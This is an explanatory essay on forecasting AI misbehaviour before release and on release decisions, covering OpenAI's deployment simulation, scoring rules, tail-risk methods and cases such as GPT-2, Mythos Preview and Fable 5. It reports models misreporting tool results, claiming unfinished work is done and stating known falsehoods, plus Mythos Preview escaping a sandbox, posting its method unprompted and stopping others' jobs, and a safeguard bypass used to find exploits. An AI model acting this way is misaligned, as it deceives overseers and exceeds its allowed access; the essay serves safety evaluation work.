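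| What to fix | The hate forecast, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Replies that break OpenAI's policy on hateful content |
| Population | ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, from users who let OpenAI use their data |
| Time window | Days 7 to 21 after release |
| Measuring method | A named AI grader with a fixed prompt, applied to a random sample of 700,000 conversations |
| Rate and probability | 20.1 per 100,000, with a 5% chance of more than 40.7 (one and a half times the old rate) |
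| Scoring rule | The logarithmic score |
| Baseline | No change from GPT-5.2's 27.1 |
| Judge | An outside auditor, who reruns the grader and publishes the result by 30 April |
| Amendments | Allowed until the auditor opens the data; the auditor scores every version and labels later changes as exploratory |

The measuring method is the easiest of these to leave loosely specified. OpenAI's later study of the same release reports GPT-5.2's hate rate as 17.8 per 100,000 instead of 27.1, presumably because the sample or the software had changed. The same study measured 39.0 for GPT-5.4. In ten of the eleven categories where the card gives an estimate, the rate measured after release was higher. OpenAI had expected real rates to be lower than the estimates because other safeguards also act on the model's replies. Some of that gap may come from the change in measurement, but the published figures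 do not show how much.

The baseline matters because a forecast can be accurate without adding information. If the rate of hateful output stays the same from one model to the next, copying last year's number gives an accurate forecast. In 2024, Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* suggested a different baseline, the predictions of a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. In Chan's scheme, a regulator writes new tests, describes them to the developer without letting it run them, and grades the developer's predictions of the results. If those predictions are no better than chance, the regulator has a reason to trust the developer's safety tests less.

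### Scores that reward honesty

A badly chosen scoring rule can reward a developer for misstating its beliefs. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that some harm will exceed a limit, and its penalty is the distance between its forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm exceeds the limit and 0 if it doesn't. An honest forecast of 30% gives a penalty of 0.7 with probability 0.3 and 0.3 with probability 0.7, or 0.42 on average. A forecast of 0% gives an average penalty of only 0.30, so the developer does better by claiming there is no chance that the harm will exceed the limit.

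A scoring rule is *proper* if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, achieves this by squaring the distance. For a forecast *p* and an outcome *o* of 1 or 0, the penalty is (*p* − *o*)². A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* expects to pay

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

The slope of this expression with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*. In the example, the average penalty is now 0.21 for the honest forecast of 30% and still 0.30 for the false forecast of 0%.

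The *logarithmic score* gives a forecast of probability *p* a penalty of −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. It is also proper, and it suits rare harms better than the Brier score does. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1 in 1,000 chance, another gives it a 1 in a million chance, and the disaster happens. Their Brier penalties are almost the same, 0.998 and 0.999998, but their logarithmic penalties are 6.9 and 13.8. A forecaster who had declared the disaster impossible would receive an infinite logarithmic penalty.

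### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI made its forecasts by *deployment simulation*, using an unreleased model to replay real past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and its results.

The researchers began with ChatGPT conversations between users and GPT-5.2, with identifying information removed. They selected user messages at random, deleted everything after each one, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Because the replay stopped there, it could not show how the user would have responded or how the conversation would have continued. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

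An automated audit then searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was yet tracking, and the team added anything of interest to its list. For each behaviour on the list, the team froze a grader, which is a fixed set of instructions that another model, GPT-5 Thinking, uses to classify whether a reply shows that behaviour. The forecast for each behaviour was the share of replayed replies that its grader flagged.

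The team then ran the same graders on about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March 2026, days 7 to 21 after release. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' products built on the model. The forecasts therefore covered much, but not all, of how people used GPT-5.4.

Models rarely recognise the replay as a test, which gives it an advantage over hand-written tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, classed at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones. If a model behaves well only when it takes a conversation for a test, little in the replay would have prompted it to do so.

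### Scoring the hate forecast

The simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would produce 25.1 hate violations per 100,000 replies, up from the 17.8 measured for GPT-5.2. The actual rate for GPT-5.4 was 39.0. The forecast correctly predicted an increase but was too low by a factor of 1.55, while a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of 2.2.

The registered score treats every reply as a small forecast of its own. If the grader flags *K* of *N* replies and the forecast rate was *p*, the average logarithmic penalty per reply is

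−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

This is the *binomial negative log-likelihood*, and a lower value is better. It breaks down if a forecaster replays 200,000 conversations, finds no violations and forecasts a rate of zero, since a single real violation would then bring an infinite penalty. To prevent this, Williams and colleagues used *Jeffreys smoothing*, which replaces *K*/*N* with

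(*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1).

A run of 200,000 with no occurrences therefore becomes a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000. The adjustment hardly changes the rates for common behaviours, and it raises GPT-5.2's hate rate only from 17.8 to 17.9.

With *K*/*N* = 0.00039, the simulation's forecast of 0.000251 scores 0.003484 and the no-change forecast of 0.000179 scores 0.003544. The difference of 0.00006 is per reply, so it adds up to 6 over 100,000 replies. The observed count was therefore about 400 times as probable (*e*⁶ ≈ 400) under the simulation's forecast as under the no-change forecast. A perfect forecast of 0.00039 would have gained 9.3 over the no-change forecast, so the simulation achieved roughly two-thirds of the possible improvement.

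This score penalises overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor. If the true rate is 40 per 100,000, then over 100,000 replies the penalty for forecasting 80 is 12.3 higher than for a perfect forecast, while the penalty for forecasting 20 is 7.7 higher. The score is still proper, so an honest forecaster has no reason to adjust the number. But anyone who uses it to compare developers will favour the one that forecast half the true rate over the one that forecast double, although the low forecast is the one that could lead to the release of a dangerous model. Chan considered penalising underestimates more heavily but saw that this would encourage developers to inflate every forecast. Chan instead suggested grading the reasoning behind a forecast as well as the number, and penalising developers that consistently overestimate.

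### Twenty forecasts and their results

The table gives all 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies. The last column shows whether the simulation or the assumption of no change scored better.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | No change |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | No change |
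| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | No change |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | No change |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | Simulation |
| Help with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | Simulation |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | Simulation |
| Other disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | Simulation |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | Simulation |
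| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Simulation |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Stating facts it has reasoned are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | No change |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | No change |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | No change |
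| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | Simulation |
| Remarking that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | Simulation |
| Asking needless questions instead of working | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Misreporting what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |

The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. OpenAI had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would score better on average, and the result does not support it (p = 0.66).

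The average depends heavily on the most common behaviours, because the same proportional error counts a hundred times as much at a rate of 300 as at a rate of 3. The simulation lost more on its bad forecast for untrue facts, in the twelfth row, than it gained in the whole upper half of the table. Without that row, the simulation would have had the better average. Dropping the row for that reason would be a mistake, but the average is a poor guide to how the method performs on rare and serious behaviours.

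Williams and colleagues put more weight on cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts test, a set of past conversations chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 (54%). The 13 cases cover seven kinds of disallowed content over three releases, and only four concern GPT-5.4. The team worked out the predictions for the other nine after the models were already in use. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, because it found no extremist replies from any of the models and so predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, the simulation's advantage is much smaller, at 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

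On release day, a developer doesn't know which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, only which changes the forecasts imply. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from the previous measured rate by at least that factor, and the rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them. In the other three (harassment, untrue facts and calculator hacking), the simulation predicted a clear fall but the rate rose. This check is harsher than the team's own, which compared simulated rates for both models so that a constant bias would cancel out, but it is closer to what someone deciding on a release would know.

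Across the three releases, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7. Five forecasts missed by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Because this made the users' messages exactly right, any remaining difference from real use had to come from the replay software. That software accounted for most of the large errors, and with a perfect replay the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI suspects the main problem was that the replay used different software from real traffic, and says it has since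 corrected this.

The simulation also predicted rates better than the older Challenging Prompts test. That test's scores can be converted into forecasts by comparing its scores for three earlier models with their real rates. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes in the test's section on non-violent crime, which gave a forecast of 0.7 violations per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. The simulation scored better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the strength of this evidence depends on how the registration changed over time.

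### Three versions of one registration

OpenAI filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026. Williams and colleagues describe this as before release, but the system card is dated 5 March. A measuring window that opened on 12 March, seven days after release, also implies a 5 March release. Time zones may explain the discrepancy, and nobody could have learned much about real use in a day. A registration should record the hour as well as the date, since its value depends on whether it was filed before release.

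After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, keeping the same categories, measuring window, hypotheses, scoring rule and statistical tests. The table above shows these later forecasts. The team filed them before anyone on it looked at the outcomes on 21 April, but too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

The team found two errors after seeing the outcomes. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for untrue facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look far worse than it was. The code that converted Challenging Prompts results into rates also contained a mistake, and correcting it made that test more competitive.

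| Version | Simulation against no change | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March forecasts | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April forecasts | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The p-values come from a *sign-flip test*. If two methods are equally good, the difference between their scores in any category could as easily have favoured the other method. With nine categories, there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign the signs. In the April version, only 3 of the 512 gave the simulation an average advantage at least as large as the one observed, and after the corrections 24 did.

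The final p-value of 24 in 512 is just under the usual 5% threshold, but Williams and colleagues don't call the result confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Researchers tend to look harder for mistakes when they dislike a result and stop looking when they like it, so a p-value computed after such a search no longer has its ordinary meaning. Here both corrections made the team's own method look worse, so that kind of bias is unlikely. The rule against calling such results confirmatory is still worth keeping, because outsiders usually can't tell which errors a team looked for and didn't find.

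The mistyped number accounts for the entire change in the comparison with the no-change forecast, from a small average advantage for the simulation to a small disadvantage. An outsider could have caught the error in April if the registration had included the data and code behind each baseline. Every version of the forecasts also needs a score, because the versions are evidence about different things. The 6 March forecasts, which were the closest to what OpenAI knew when it released the model, did not clearly beat either competitor. The April results are evidence about an improved method that OpenAI can use for later models.

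### Misbehaviour that nobody had listed

OpenAI also registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The audit of real conversations found none.

The threshold follows from the sample size. The team assumed that its audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new behaviours that common, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The rule of three would give a lower bound of 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample, but it applies only if the auditor recognises a behaviour the first time it occurs.

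The weak point is the assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times. The team's evidence is that its audit, run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before that model's release, but this is one success with a fairly common behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a harder test of a related monitor, which watches coding agents inside the company. OpenAI deleted each known kind of misbehaviour in turn from the monitor's instructions to see whether it would still catch that kind. The monitor still gave 95% of serious cases at least a moderate rating, but it rated fewer than half as serious, and human reviewers mainly read the cases rated serious. An audit of ChatGPT traffic could well have similar gaps.

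### What the forecasts leave out

The method can forecast only what a grader can detect in a log. The category for emotional reliance counts replies that encourage dependence, which were three times as common as forecast, but the logs don't record whether any user became dependent. A forecast could also look accurate when it isn't, because OpenAI used the same graders before and after release. If they failed to recognise a kind of hate speech, it would be missing from both the forecast and the result. Several graders rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and would stop working if models learned to keep signs of deception out of it.

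A forecast that holds from day 7 to day 21 may still fail by day 60. Williams and colleagues found that, in earlier releases, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it did between that model and the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's adjustments to the running system.

OpenAI has continued to use the simulation. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, it estimated that about 0.056% of replies would break the harassment policy, and warned of "significant biases" in its estimates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which the new model received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and its predecessor received 73. The card presents this mainly as a comparison between the two models. The comparison is useful, but it gives outsiders less to check than a registered rate with a date for measuring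 it.

The Astra simulation may also have been easier for the model to recognise as a test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, but the comparison is rough because several different models produced that traffic. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so stated suspicion doesn't explain its better record, though unstated suspicion might.

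In all of this work, OpenAI held the conversation data, made the forecasts, ran the graders and announced the results. To see what an outsider could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Researchers built it by giving people free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the transcripts. OpenAI wrote in a companion post that there was little reason to assume this would work, since people now use chatbots differently. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would show less of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

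That is accurate enough for an outsider to notice a tenfold error in a company's published rate, but not a twofold one. The graders in that comparison could read the models' private reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat also consists of conversations with OpenAI's earlier models, and may work less well for another company's models.

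### Forecasting rare behaviour

OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. To measure rarer ones, Williams and colleagues propose that future versions replay risky conversations more often and correct for this afterwards. For example, if a developer samples conversations about poisons at 100 times their natural rate, it counts each failure among them as one-hundredth of a failure. The method works only if the developer has guessed correctly which conversations are risky.

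Another approach extracts more information from each prompt. A model's replies vary, so a prompt that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful answer for every prompt in a test set, even if no harmful answer ever appears. They find that if *p* is the probability for the riskiest prompt among *n*, −ln *p* tends to shrink by a constant proportion each time *n* grows tenfold.

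As a hypothetical example of the extrapolation, suppose −ln *p* is 12 for the worst prompt in 100 and 9 for the worst in 1,000, which are probabilities of about 6 in a million and 1 in 8,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln *p* by 0.75. Two more increases give 9 × 0.75² ≈ 5.1, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce a harmful answer about 0.6% of the time. A tester who read only the replies to the first 1,000 prompts would probably have seen nothing wrong.

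Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical method did so in 72%. Even with a margin as wide as a factor of ten, a forecast is far more informative than a clean test record, which is compatible with anything from no risk to a serious one. However, the forecasts rely on little data, because the line is fitted to only the ten riskiest prompts in each set. To save time, most of the experiments measured the probability of particular words or sentences rather than checking whether a whole answer would help anyone.

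In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried a related method on 7,725 harmful requests, made by rewording 309 originals 25 times each. Estimates from a random 30% of the requests reliably predicted how bad the worst of the remaining 70% would be. The test was fairly easy because a random split usually puts rewordings of the same request on both sides.

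Both methods assume that future prompts will be more numerous but otherwise similar to the tested ones. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt, but a determined attacker changes approach after each refusal. Ordinary users also change what they ask when a new model can do something its predecessor could not, and a replay of old conversations does not include those new requests.

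## Deciding on release before the answer is known

A forecast reduces the uncertainty about a new model, but the developer still has to decide on release while some uncertainty remains. It can release the model to everyone, release it to a few chosen users, release it with provisional safeguards that it expects to loosen later, delay release until a study is finished, or withhold the model altogether. Delay also deprives people of the model's benefits in the meantime. A short calculation shows which facts the choice depends on.

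### Weighing harm against delay

Suppose a developer believes that its model is harmful with probability *p*. A harmful model does damage worth *h* each week for *T* weeks, until someone detects the problem and the developer corrects it. It also does damage *I* that no correction can undo, such as deaths. The expected loss from releasing now is

*p* × (*hT* + *I*).

The alternative is to wait *W* weeks for a study. If the study gives the right answer and the developer fixes any problem before release, waiting avoids this whole loss, but users give up a benefit worth *b* each week. The two choices are equally good when

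*p* = *bW* / (*hT* + *I*),

which is the break-even probability. Below it the developer should release, and above it the developer should wait.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users would gain $4 million a week from the model and the study takes ten weeks, so waiting costs $40 million. A harmful model would do $15 million of damage a week for ten weeks, plus $50 million of irreversible damage, for a total of $200 million. Releasing and waiting break even when the probability of harm is 40 ÷ 200 = 20%. A developer should therefore release the model if it puts the risk at 10% and wait if it puts the risk at 30%.

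If better monitoring cuts the time needed to correct the problem from ten weeks to two, the possible damage falls to $80 million and the break-even probability rises to 50%. Even instant correction would raise it only to 80%, because $50 million of the damage would remain. Suppose instead that the developer publishes the weights, so it cannot correct anything and the damage continues for 100 weeks, until newer models make this one irrelevant. The possible damage is then $1,550 million, and the break-even probability drops to 2.6%. A developer that puts the risk at 10% could therefore reasonably offer the model on its own servers but not publish the weights.

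The calculation includes everyone's gains and losses, so a developer that considers only its own may reach a different answer. If it earns half of the $40 million benefit and would have to pay for a tenth of the $200 million in damage, its gain and loss are both $20 million, and it would lose nothing by releasing a model it knew to be harmful.

The next table adds two intermediate choices. The assumptions are that the chosen users in a limited release account for 40% of the benefit but only 5% of the damage, and that provisional safeguards block 80% of the damage but also 10% of the benefit. The figures are expected losses over the ten weeks, in millions of dollars.

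| Choice | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Delay for the study | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Release to chosen users | 24.5 | 26 | 29 |
| Release with provisional safeguards | 6 | 12 | 24 |

Safeguards have the lowest expected loss in every column, but only because they are assumed to block 80% of the damage. If they block 20%, the expected loss at 50% risk is $84 million, more than twice the cost of delay. The developer's estimate of how well its safeguards work is itself a prediction, usually based on stand-in measures.

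The limited release does well at 20% risk because of who its users are. Releasing the model to a random tenth of the public would bring a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the damage, so the result would always fall between those of full release and delay. A developer would have reason to choose such a release only if it expected to learn something from the first users.

### What waiting is worth

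Economists studying conservation worked out the value of such learning in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues waiting when a decision is irreversible. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates the argument for a piece of wild land. The owner can leave the land alone and still develop it later, after learning more about what each choice is worth, but cannot restore it once it is developed.

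Let *B*₀ be the later benefit of holding back and *B*₁ the later benefit of having gone ahead. The *option value* of holding back is

E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁]),

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what the owner can expect if the truth comes out before the choice, and the second is what the owner can expect by choosing on averages. The difference is never negative, since an owner who learns something can always ignore it.

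Publishing a model's weights has the same structure. In another invented example, a model has an 80% chance of being harmless. Publishing its weights will bring $100 million in later benefits if it is harmless and cause $300 million in damage if it is harmful. The average value of publishing is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = $20 million, so a developer that had to decide without knowing which is true would publish. A developer that waits until it knows will publish only if the model is harmless, which is worth 0.8 × 100 = $80 million on average. The difference of $60 million is the option value, and publishing now makes sense only if the earlier release is worth more than that. If it is worth $25 million, the net gain from waiting is $35 million. Economists call both the $60 million and the $35 million "option value", and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014)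 explains how the two are related.

Waiting has option value only if the developer learns something in time that could change its decision. Without a study, the developer faces the same average outcomes later as it does now. Suppose a small trial could move the estimated risk from 20% to either 15% or 25%. Publication would still break even at 25%, so neither result would give the developer a reason to change its decision, and waiting for the trial would have no option value.

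For several of the claims sorted in the first section, no study will produce results in time, because the answer comes only after the model has been replaced or only through mass use. In these cases the developer should use what it already knows to choose among release, limited release, safeguards and withholding the model.

A delay can still give a company time to build safeguards. Righetti notes in the essay for METR that classifiers against weapons misuse probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that starts building them only after a trial shows danger will have to choose between a long delay and an unprotected model. Righetti therefore treats when to start building safeguards and when they must work reliably as separate questions.

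### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can change it or switch it off for everyone at once. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the episode to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for all users on 12 June. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the researchers' method more than 99% of the time.

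If Anthropic had published the weights, neither the suspension nor the new classifier would have affected the copies that people had already downloaded. Withdrawing a hosted model ends further use, but it does not undo the damage *I* in the calculation, and users keep whatever the model has already told them.

The stages before release also differ in how reversible they are. METR notes that a company can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but stopping training doesn't end the risk of theft, because the existing weights can still be stolen. A developer that eventually wants to publish weights can host the model first, then decide whether to publish after seeing how people use it. In 2019, OpenAI instead published weights from the start, beginning with the smallest model.

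### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fake social media posts and automate spam. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI wrote in a longer report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), that the gaps between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

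Nobody could recall a version once it was out, but OpenAI could still decide whether to release the next one. It watched for signs of misuse and for other groups building similar models, and it considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each size. It also shared the larger versions with four outside research teams. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just published, could change its plan to release the full model.

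The November results were mixed. In a Cornell survey, the full model's writing scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May one. OpenAI treated the small gain over the August version as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a usable system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

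That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because the downloaded copies didn't run through OpenAI's servers and it could see misuse only if somebody discussed it or got caught. OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more coherently, so a clean record for the small versions was poor evidence about the large one.

OpenAI had not stated in advance what credibility score, detection rate or finding from a partner would stop the release. It could therefore treat the propaganda result and the weak detector as reasons for caution without changing its plan. By November, withholding the model would have achieved little because others had released larger models since August. OpenAI went ahead partly to give future developers an example of a complete staged release.

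Critics at the time objected more to the publicity than to the delay. The digital-rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had staged the release of a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted". The delay did little harm, since it held back a hard-to-use text generator for nine months. It produced some evidence, but it could not test the main fear, large-scale misuse of a fluent model.

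### A limited release in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that maintain important software, which could use it only for defensive security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains why. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, an ability that would be as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic still judged catastrophic risks to be low, and its scaling policy did not require the restriction. The company restricted the model because of serious but smaller harms that the policy's thresholds do not cover.

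This kind of limited release does well in the table. The chosen users could do an unusual amount of good with the model by repairing flaws before attackers found them, and they had little reason to misuse it.

Anthropic made an early version of the model available to its own staff on 24 February, six weeks before the decision about outside users. It did so after a 24-hour review, which it had introduced for this model because of the risk to its internal systems. The review found no evidence that the model was pursuing aims of its own. Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model did both, and then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. In another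 case, a researcher asked it to stop one job on a shared server, and it stopped everyone's similar jobs.

Anthropic wrote that the review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in monitored internal use. The very long working sessions that worried the company most were hard to imitate in automated tests, and the few people allowed to test the model could not reproduce the variety of real work. The one-day limit also encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience that summer, when the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after limited use revealed new kinds of failure that its tests had not caught. The company restored limited access in July, according to Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026).

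Internal use can serve as a first, closely watched stage of release. It is also a real deployment, to a small number of people with access to unusually sensitive systems, and developers need to decide on it separately before it starts.

In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. It did so less than three months later with Fable 5, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that outside hackers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and had found none. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Whether this met the April condition was a matter of judgement, because Anthropic had not specified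 how resistant the safeguards had to be or named an outside judge. The version without these restrictions is still available only to vetted security and life-science organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the latest release, from November 2026.

When a company decides who gets early access to its model, it also decides who can criticise it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" make this decision, so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering report. Such a board would have been useful in April, when almost no outsiders except the model's partners could check Anthropic's account of it.

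### Paying for caution

Provisional safeguards can make a model less useful, as they did with Fable 5. When its classifiers detect a risky request, they pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic set them to catch many requests that were probably harmless, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Biologists were affected much more, because the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold the model back for "weeks or months" while engineers made the classifiers more precise.

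In August, two months after launch, an update reduced the number of biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company was therefore later willing to let through most of the requests it had blocked at launch, many of them everyday questions about health or lab results. The wide block still spared everyone else the delay, which was probably a good trade for two months but would have been a bad one if Anthropic had never revisited it.

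Provisional safeguards are easier to revisit when users can see them. Anthropic initially hid its restrictions on requests about developing advanced AI models because hidden safeguards are harder to probe and the company could aim them more narrowly. Users could not tell when an answer was restricted, so they could not report mistakes. In an announcement quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic said it would make the restrictions visible and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff".

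The June suspension was a precaution that took Fable 5 away from every user for 19 days. Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models, including competitors', could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the suspension prevented very little harm. Anthropic's early use of ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 was far less disruptive, though it may also have been unnecessary for preventing misuse by beginners.

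### How much evidence should a restriction need?

Drawbacks like these are one reason many people want strong evidence of harm before governments restrict AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), collect several statements of this view before arguing against its stricter forms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for rules "rooted in science and fact" when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, argued the same year that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" measures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think numerical estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them.

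Requiring near-certain evidence of harm means setting the break-even probability in the earlier calculation close to 100%. That is right only if the possible damage is no larger than the loss from waiting. Requiring proof of safety means setting it close to zero, which is right only if the damage would be enormous or permanent.

The objection about calibration is serious, but a developer can partly avoid it by working out the break-even probability first and then asking whether anyone can defend an estimate below it. For the published weights in the first example, the break-even probability was 2.6%, and a developer that cannot credibly put the risk below that should not publish. But the same method can justify almost any restriction if someone imagines a large enough disaster. With $1 trillion of possible damage and a $40 million cost of delay, the break-even probability is 1 in 25,000,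 and no forecaster has a record that could distinguish this from 1 in a million. For risks of that kind, the sceptics are right that the number adds little to the argument behind it.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is unrepresentative. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published an account of what went wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure get less study than those that are easy to measure, and unprecedented harms have no record at all. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those missions had reassured engineers. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, nine successful flights cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 28%.

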